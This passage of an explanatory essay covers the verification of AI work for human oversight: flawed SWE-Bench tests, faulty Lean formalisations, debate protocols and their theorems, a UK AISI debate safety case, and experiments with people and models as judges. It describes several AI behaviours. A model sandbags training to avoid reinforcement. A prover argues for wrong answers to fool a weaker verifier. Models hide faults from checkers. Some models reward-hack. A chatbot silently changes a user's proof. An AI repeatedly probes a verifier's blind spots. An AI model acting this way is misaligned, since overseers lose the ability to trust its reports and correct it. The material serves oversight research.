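For SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents also investigated the 286 problems, with a researcher making the final decision. This second review found 200 faulty problems, 27.4% of the whole set. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This figure is lower, but OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

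If correct code is code that does what people wanted, a test that is too strict weakens what proof systems call completeness, because it rejects some correct code, and a test that is too lax weakens soundness, because it accepts some incorrect code. Either can happen even when the computer runs every test correctly.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified was likely to miss tests that check too little, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. The other 362 problems may also have faults. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named such tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all problems, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

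Models can also pass faulty problems. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the problems are faulty, the model with that score passed at least a third of the faulty ones, because the tests were lax or because it guessed or remembered what they required. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

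These audits give some support to the reply about recognition. Three experts had approved each SWE-bench Verified problem in advance, and OpenAI later used a capable model's failures to decide where to look for mistakes. People may therefore find it easier to spot a faulty definition once they have answers to compare with it. But the work took at least six engineers for each small software change, and they could all read the code. A plan that none of them understood would be much harder to check.

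### Shared concepts and misstated theorems

The `edit_only` problem also shows that an incomplete description can be enough for a reader who already knows the rest. Similarly, people may not have to spell out all their values to an AI that has learned the concepts they use. Suppose the AI could rank the engineer's 2^40 candidate predicates by how likely she is to mean each one. If the right one were among the first 1,000, ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify it. The instruction "keep the hospital supplied" could then stand for many conditions that nobody has listed.

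The AI now has the full definition, but the verifier has only the phrase. This leads back to Chen and colleagues' open problem, because the verifier has no description of the computation it must check. (This connection is an inference.) The engineer also can't tell from the phrase whether the AI's concept matches hers.

Translations of mathematical statements into formal language often go wrong, even though mathematicians share their concepts about as exactly as anyone does. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, but the kernel can't determine whether that statement means what its author intended.

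Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases there was also a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These figures aren't error rates, because several collections are copies of one another and some warnings are false alarms.

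Some faults arise because a formula can look exactly like the one in a textbook but mean something different in Lean. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, and 2/0 also equals 0. In other cases, the translator left out a condition. In one problem, the conditions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion.

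Sometimes the original statement was already wrong, so even a faithful translation into Lean would keep the error. One problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x. The numbers x = 1 and y = 4 satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 16, and give u = 2. But 1 + 2√3 isn't a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps x and u, giving u + x√3 = (2 + √3)^n.

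*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examines miniF2F, one of the five collections, and identifies 16 problems that have no solution as stated. It also describes formal statements that are easier than the originals, for example because they cover only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. The second kind of error is harder to notice. People may become suspicious when every attempt to prove a false statement fails, but a valid proof of a statement that is too easy gives them no obvious reason to look further.

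*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI to compare its formal statements with the published papers and to look for a simpler proof or a disproof, since either would suggest a mistranslation. The engineer could test her rule similarly by asking for obviously terrible plans that satisfy it. (This application is an inference.) The method won't catch every mistake, because a statement can be slightly wrong and still be as hard to prove as the right one.

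### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be right or fixable, but worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

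Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, in some cases correcting the claims or clarifying their assumptions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Even in mathematics, people want answers to be relevant as well as correct, and a proof checker can't judge relevance.

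A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof.

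In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two proofs don't match, though they accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem. In one lemma, for example, the written proof claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. The written lemma therefore makes a stronger claim than the one Lean checked. They say the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they don't say the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

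A much simpler example from the same work shows how this can happen. The task is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gives a chatbot an incorrect proof that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asks for a Lean version. The chatbot corrects the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) without telling her and returns a valid proof. If the user sees only that Lean accepted the proof, she may wrongly conclude that her own argument was sound.

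Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which would make fully reliable automatic translation impossible. Their argument applies to methods that must work for every text, so a mathematician can still compare one formal statement with its original.

An overseer who needs only the theorem has to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on, but not the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. Formal proof can therefore save her a great deal of work, even though she is still responsible for the definition. If she wants to reuse a step of the written argument, she has to check that step separately.

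### Rules that cover only a few dangers

The engineer might not need a full definition of a good plan. She could use a narrower rule to exclude the worst outcomes and judge the rest herself. Ashby's theory allows a target to consist of separate conditions. In his example of a railway signalman, the acceptable outcomes "will certainly include a component 'no collision'" and probably others.

Narrow rules can be much cheaper to specify. Suppose the 20 bits now stand for yes-or-no facts about a plan's effects, such as whether the hospital loses power. The number of answers needed to pick out a rule depends on what kind of rule it is:

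| Kind of rule | Number of such rules, at most | Yes-or-no answers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that must never be true | 2^20 | 20 |
| Any rule that depends on 3 of the facts | 291,840 | 19 |
| Any rule that depends on 5 of the facts | about 2^46 | 46 |
| Any rule that depends on 10 of the facts | about 2^1,042 | 1,042 |
| Any rule at all | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The first row is the most practical. The engineer says for each of the 20 facts whether a plan may ever make it true. She can understand these questions, whereas in the other rows the answers may be enough only if someone can find questions that split the remaining rules in half.

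A list of this kind can't express trade-offs. Earlier, the engineer would accept a two-hour blackout in one district if it kept a hospital running. The list has to either forbid that blackout in every plan, which rules out some good plans, or permit it in every plan, which lets through plans that black out the district for no reason. A rule that depends on three facts could handle this trade-off with little effort. The effort rises steeply only when many facts interact, as they may in a full account of what people value.

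The narrow rule avoids Chen and colleagues' open problem because the verifier has a written description of what to check. But someone still has to work out which facts a plan would make true. The earlier protocols can help with that if people agree on a model of the grid or can judge the plan's effects for themselves.

But a rule against a few dangers permits everything else. For example, a signalman could prevent every collision by never letting a train move, which is presumably why Ashby expected other conditions as well. The engineer's list also covers only the facts somebody thought to include. If the repair crew's safety isn't among those 20 facts, her answers won't protect the crew, and she will have to notice the danger when she reads the plan.

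## When the debaters choose which claims the judge sees

Debate is meant to spare the engineer from reading a long plan in full. The two AIs narrow their dispute to a single claim, and she judges only that claim. How much she can infer from her verdict about the rest of the plan depends on whether the debaters followed the right branch of the argument. The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest one can always find the branch that contains the error, but real debaters may not be able to.

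### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both judges and debaters. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they could not stop one. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

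Suppose Alice argues that a plan is safe using 1,000 smaller claims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob, the opposing debater, knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because almost every plan of this type has failed before, but this doesn't help him find the false claim.

If the engineer checks one claim at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Bob has to guess too, so he does no better. Arguing in stages doesn't help him, because he then has to guess correctly at every stage, as in the parity debate. The engineer would have to check 950 of the claims to find the flaw with 95% probability, as with one false oracle answer among 1,000. That is most of the work that debate was supposed to save her.

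She can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because Alice might be honest, with 1,000 true claims, and Bob might be lying. In both cases the engineer sees a long argument, one claim that checks out, and two debaters who disagree about the rest. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a flaw, finding that one claim is true lowers her estimate only to about 49.97%.

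The problem can arise even when both debaters are sure of the answer. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits has factors without finding any. Alice can still claim that it has none, and split this into two claims: that it has no prime factor below some number X, and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

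In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is. She picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it. After doing this many times, she has probably assumed enough false claims to support almost any conclusion, and each looks like something an honest debater might say.

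Honest arguments can be just as long. In one of the physics debates, the honest argument already had about 30 parts when less than half of it had been written out. The largest disagreement about any part was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

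They concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if there were one. The argument must therefore either be short or remain valid unless many of its parts are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument a layperson could check step by step.

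Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in that form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different remedy. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the current version:

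1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. An agreed rule determines whether the main claim would be true in that case.
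5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the last one.

The payoffs reward Alice for exposing errors in Bob's estimates. Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim, and let a be 1 if Alice says it is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. The outcome v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. With k rounds still to go, Alice receives

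r^k × a × (v − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, v is the person's verdict instead of a random draw. The number r is less than 1, so the stakes rise from round to round. Alice also receives r^(d+1) at the start, where d is the number of times she splits a claim, if a random draw from Bob's opening probability agrees with her answer.

For example, suppose everyone agrees to call a relay reliable if most of nine test reports are sound and favourable, and six of them are. Alice truthfully says that the relay is reliable. She splits the claim only once, so d is 1, and r is 1/3. If Bob says that the relay is only 40% likely to be reliable, he has two ways to continue. He can be honest about the reports, which contradicts his opening estimate. Or he can stay consistent by claiming that there is a 60% chance that some two of the six good reports are flawed. If he treats every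 pair alike, this makes each report 20% likely to be flawed. Alice's average payoffs are:

| Bob's strategy | Start | Random draw | Person's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Says 40%, then honest about the reports | 0.044 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.244 |
| Says 40%, then doubts the reports to match | 0.044 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.244 |

Bob loses more than twice as much by lying, whichever way he does it. In the last row, he can't avoid a loss by spreading his doubts thinly, because a false majority requires at least two bad reports among the six.

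### The stability condition

This protection depends on how sensitive the main claim is to errors in its subclaims. Suppose Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if his errors, even in the most damaging arrangement, can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In the relay example ρ is 3, because an error of 1/3 in each of the six good reports can overturn the majority with certainty. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

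If an argument needs all 1,000 of its claims to be true, ρ is 1,000. Suppose Alice honestly presents such an argument under the relay example's payoffs. Bob can say that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one claim is false, and that each claim is equally likely to be the false one. His probabilities are then consistent, and he gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can challenge any of them, but even though she is right, she gains only 0.001, compared with 0.111 against an honest Bob.

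If Alice is dishonest and one claim really is false, Bob can give exactly the same estimates. She will usually pick a true claim and gain 0.001, but once in 1,000 times she will pick the false one and lose 0.999. Her average payoff is zero. An honest argument therefore earns only a thousandth of a point more than an obfuscated one, and it would take on the order of 1,000 debates to tell them apart. (The calculations for the relay and the 1,000 claims are applications of the published payoffs.)

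When the condition fails, Alice can lose with a true claim but doesn't get a false one accepted. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. This is reassuring if rejection is harmless, but if the grid is already failing, rejecting a correct repair plan can be as bad as accepting a wrong one.

Alice can try to find another argument for the same conclusion, since she needs only one stable argument. Scientific claims that rest on many independent studies may have one. A mathematical proof is often unstable because one false step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

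### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

(fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as we like if Bob has enough computing power. An Alice who gives wrong answers to a fifth of the questions therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can guarantee herself. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable and full of flaws that nobody can find.

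Training should therefore favour correct answers if it reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best reply to it. In that equilibrium, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, which is more than 95% when ε is 1%. But the conditions have to hold on nearly all questions. In the relay example, where ρ^(d+1) is 9, Alice would have to be able to answer the subclaims on all but about one question in 900, and her arguments would have to be stable just as often.

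The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But the proof's procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a question that people can't answer. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

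The bound on Bob's computing power also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For nine subclaims the factor is about 134 million, and for 1,000 it has more than 900 digits. Alice therefore has to split a long argument in stages. If she repeatedly halves a list of 1,024 claims that must all be true, ρ is only 2 at each stage, but the difficulty of finding one flaw in a long list still makes the reward small. With ten stages, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is 1/2^11, or 1/2,048.

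The protocol of Li and colleagues, in which Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive, gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. The guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If Alice makes a false claim, each debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so 191 debates are enough to expose the claim with 95% probability.

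### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of one that relies heavily on debate. The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside an offline data centre. It gets a question that would take people one to three working weeks to answer, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

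The case has four main claims. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game. In that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes on only a small fraction of questions. The fraction stays small while people are using the system. And a system with so few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome. To support these claims, the developers need five things:

| Requirement | Purpose | Does the theory provide it? |
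|---|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | Show that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding moves that training would reward | No |
| A solution to obfuscated arguments | Stop Alice from winning with a flaw nobody can find | Yes, but honest arguments must be stable to win |
| Good human input | Make the judgements at the end of each debate mostly correct | No, the theorems assume it |
| Online training | Keep the error rate from rising during use | No, it is a choice about how to run the system |
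| A low-stakes setting | Ensure that a few mistakes can't do great harm | No, it depends on what the system can affect |

Exploration guarantees are necessary because a model could hold back in training. Suppose Bob knows a strong objection to one kind of false claim but never uses it, because he doesn't want training to reinforce it. His results may stop improving, so training appears to have reached an equilibrium when it hasn't. UK AISI doesn't know how to rule this out. One proposal is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her score hardly drops, she was probably not relying on a weakness that better exploration would have exposed.

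Human judgement matters even if the debaters play perfectly, because the judges see so little of the argument. Alice might use "load" to mean average load in one subclaim and peak load in another. Both subclaims could be true while the conclusion is false, and a judge who sees only one wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to judge isolated steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

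The last two requirements deal with the mistakes that remain. With online training, debates continue during use, and the developers keep retraining the system on the results. UK AISI then treats every mistake as if the system had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and 1% are bad, there will be about ten bad actions. That may be tolerable if it takes 100 to sabotage a research project, but not on the engineer's grid, where a single bad step can black out the hospital.

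UK AISI says the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". The sketch also relied on the prover-estimator debate theorem as it stood before Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it. Stability plays the same role in the corrected version but is defined differently, and UK AISI had no evidence that real research questions were stable under either definition.

### Early experiments

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tried debate with images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a simple classifier, saw only a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. In later experiments, the debaters could read a long text that the judge could not see, and the judge had to answer questions about it.

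Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise later studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks without a hidden text, and found that debate didn't consistently do better on them than letting the judge answer alone.

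Debate may help the engineer less than it helps a judge who can't see the text, because the hidden text settles the question and the judge could understand the relevant passage once somebody pointed it out. The engineer can already read the whole plan, but she may not understand it or have time to work through its consequences.

### People and models as judges in 2025 and 2026

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The experiments with people had 507 judges in total, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

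After a debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise with debate was statistically significant and the fall was not. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a final difference of nine points could easily be due to chance. (The group sizes and this comparison are inferences from the published percentages.)

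*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19, reports a smaller gain from debate but a clearer comparison with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Here the two groups began at nearly the same level, and the final gap of ten points was significant. Accuracy with a single adviser fell most among people who had started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

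Debate was less helpful to models. Carro and colleagues tested several as judges of the same statements, without giving them any particular beliefs beforehand:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
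| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The stronger models could already answer most of the questions, so the debates had little to add. That can't explain the result for Gemma, a small model with less knowledge than the others, which did slightly worse than a coin toss after the debates. A large gap between debater and judge seems to have helped people but hurt Gemma's performance, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether debate works.

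Even people's accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for the engineer, because more than two in five of their verdicts are wrong. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident voters raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving their final answers did not improve accuracy.

### The comparison with a single adviser

In these experiments, the researchers assign the sides, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the adviser is therefore right 50% of the time. If the adviser could choose its side and picked the right answer 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. The usual comparison shows how well people resist a misleading adviser, which is what matters if the AI may be hostile. It doesn't show that debate is better than advice from an AI that is usually honest.

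*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports from earlier work that judges agree more often with stronger advisers, and so become less accurate when the adviser is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, a stronger opponent can point out what the adviser has left out.

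Some recent work tests debate as a way to train models rather than to help someone decide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares how accurate a weaker judge's rewards are after it sees a debate, hears a single adviser, or sees only the answer. The judge can read the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the researchers don't rely on hiding a text from it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a strong model with rewards from a fixed, weaker judge. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task well. Carro and colleagues call the paper's result the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. They also cite another 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

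The advantage may shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games in which a weaker overseer tried to supervise a stronger system. At a fixed gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but success in all four games became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger.

### What put the judge at a disadvantage

In the early studies with hidden texts, the judges lacked information that the debaters could see. In the studies by Carro and colleagues and on COVID-19 claims, they instead lacked knowledge of the subject, and perhaps skill in weighing arguments. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that score higher than the judges on standard tests, but such scores combine many abilities, so we can't tell from them which one made the difference.

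Neither kind of study tests the gap in computing power that the theorems are about. A person can read a debate of six turns, each up to 100 words, in a few minutes. The judge sees the whole argument, so no unseen branch can contain the flaw. This makes the results a poor guide to obfuscated arguments, which work only when the argument is too long to check. UK AISI made a similar point about earlier experiments, most of which used the same set of reading questions and broke arguments down very little.

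The physics debates of 2020 come closest to testing this, because the arguments branched beyond what anyone could check, and dishonest debaters learned to exploit that. But the debaters were people, and Barnes and Christiano don't report how often the tactic worked. A better experiment could use a large program in which researchers had planted a bug. The debaters would know from a failed test that the program was wrong, but not which of its thousands of lines contained the bug, and the judge would have time to read only a few lines.

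## When the prover can search for the verifier's mistakes

The debate experiments measured how often judges were right about statements that researchers had chosen. An AI that wanted a bad plan approved would choose the plan itself, and it might get many chances, so the engineer could be right about nearly all the plans she usually sees and still be easy to fool.

### Two verifiers with the same average error

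Suppose two verifiers each accept one false claim in 10,000 on average. One makes fresh random choices for every check, and any false claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. The other always gives the same verdict on the same claim, so it accepts certain false claims every time and always rejects the rest.

| | Coin-tossing verifier | Fixed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random false claim passes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
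| Chance that the worst false claim passes | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Chance that the worst false claim passes twice | 1 in 100 million | Certain |

A test on random false claims doesn't distinguish these verifiers. But soundness error is measured on the worst false claim, so it is 1/10,000 for the coin-tossing verifier and 1 for the fixed verifier, the same as for a verifier that accepts everything. A dishonest prover only has to find one of the fixed verifier's mistakes to fool it.

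People and trained models are unlikely to spread their mistakes evenly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier work in which language models judging answers agreed well with people, but favoured some answers for their length or position, and also favoured their own. The paper also argues that a success rate averaged over people or tasks is no evidence of a bound that holds against every prover.

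The same researchers also tested a prover that deliberately defended false answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and told it to argue for wrong ones. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), although the difference could be due to chance.

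Haiku's error rate also depended heavily on the questions. When Sonnet answered the science questions honestly, it got 47 wrong at first, and Haiku accepted seven of those answers unchanged (15%). On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers (32%) and 24 of 96 right ones (25%). Someone who estimated Haiku's error rate from the science questions would have badly underestimated it on the harder set.

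### Ten thousand attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance s of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^N.

If the verifier has an independent chance s = 1/10,000 of accepting each false claim, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 1% after 100 attempts, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. An AI that submitted one false claim a second would make 10,000 attempts in under three hours.

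A sound protocol can handle this search with little extra checking. If the AI makes N attempts and each has at most a probability s of passing a false claim, the total risk is at most N × s. Requiring each claim to pass twice with fresh random coins lowers s from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, so the probability that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is at most 1%. In the test for different networks, each round halves the error, so the verifier needs only ten more rounds to offset a thousand times as many attempts.

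Repeating a check with new random choices reduces only the errors that depend on those choices. Suppose a human reviewer accepts 1% of false claims. If all her mistakes are random slips, requiring a claim to pass a second reading lowers the rate to 0.01%, and a third lowers it to 0.0001%. But if half of the false claims she accepts get through because of something she doesn't know, she will accept them on every reading, and the rate will never drop below 0.5%. An AI that found one of these claims could count on her accepting it.

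More reviewers may not help if they share a blind spot. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked some language models to hide faults in Python programs and others to detect them. Each checking model judged a program five times and its majority verdict counted, which should remove most random errors. Yet only three of the checking models detected one particular fault written by GPT-4o.

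The engineer could use reviewers with different training and expertise, but she would need evidence that their mistakes are unrelated. If two reviewers each accept 1% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both accept about one false claim in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, she would have to show them about 30,000 false claims without both accepting the same one, and the result would still be an average over the claims she chose.

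### What verdicts reveal

An adaptive adversary, a prover that chooses each move after seeing earlier verdicts, can also learn from its failures. A series of k accept-or-reject verdicts carries at most k bits, but 20 verdicts could, at best, identify a verifier's one weakness among a million candidates. Most verdicts reveal much less than one bit because their outcome is nearly certain in advance.

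In sum-check, old verdicts don't help the prover, because each run uses new coin flips. They help when a verifier keeps reusing a secret, such as a set of hidden tests. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound on this effect. If the tests mislead with probability at most β for any program chosen in advance, they mislead with probability at most 2^k × β for a program chosen after seeing k bits of results.

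This holds because there are at most 2^k possible sets of results, and each leads the AI to one next program. The chance that the test misleads about at least one of these programs is at most the sum of the chances for each program. With β at one in a million, the bound is about 0.1% after ten verdicts, but after 20 it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

The bound is much better when few verdicts are surprising. If at most five of 1,000 verdicts differ from what everyone expected, there are about 8 × 10^12 possible patterns, so describing one takes 43 bits instead of 1,000. The same paper uses this observation in a method called SparseValidate.

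### How many questions a fixed sample can answer

Suppose the engineer has records of 10,000 incidents, drawn at random from all those that might happen on her grid. She uses them to estimate how often control programs would fail. If someone wrote all the programs before anyone looked at the data, she could test more than 10^19 of them with a 1% risk that even one estimate was off by more than five percentage points.

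But when each program depends on the results of earlier tests, the AI can end up with one that works on these 10,000 incidents and fails on others. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes this happening in machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Competitors saw their score on the same hidden test set after each submission, and a final evaluation on fresh data often showed that they had overfitted to that test set.

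The usual advice is to collect fresh data for every question. In the engineer's case, about 1,060 incidents are enough to answer one question to within five percentage points with a 1% risk of error, so 1,000 adaptive questions would take about a million. She can use fewer by adding a little random noise to each answer, which hides the details of individual incidents. The sample size then needs to grow only with the square root of the number of questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

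For a sample of n items and a fixed tolerance for error, the main results are:

| Questions | Method of answering | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Exact averages | Exponential in n |
| Adaptive | Exact averages | About n |
| Adaptive | Averages with random error | About n² |
| Adaptive | A method that may take exponential time | Nearly exponential in n |

The n² in the third row is close to the best possible. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than n³ adaptive questions in general. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to about n². Both results rely on a standard cryptographic assumption and on each item having too many attributes for the sample to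 cover every combination. If the number of attributes is around n², Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even to methods with unlimited computing power. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the guarantees for adaptive questions and extended them to many other statistics.

With 10,000 incidents, n² is 100 million, leaving out constants. A long training run could plausibly ask more questions than that. But the limits describe the worst case, in which the questioner knows the true distribution and picks questions that reveal the sample. Most data analysts aren't trying to do this, so they may get reliable answers for much longer. A capable AI working against the engineer is closer to the questioner in the proofs. (The application to AI oversight is an inference.)

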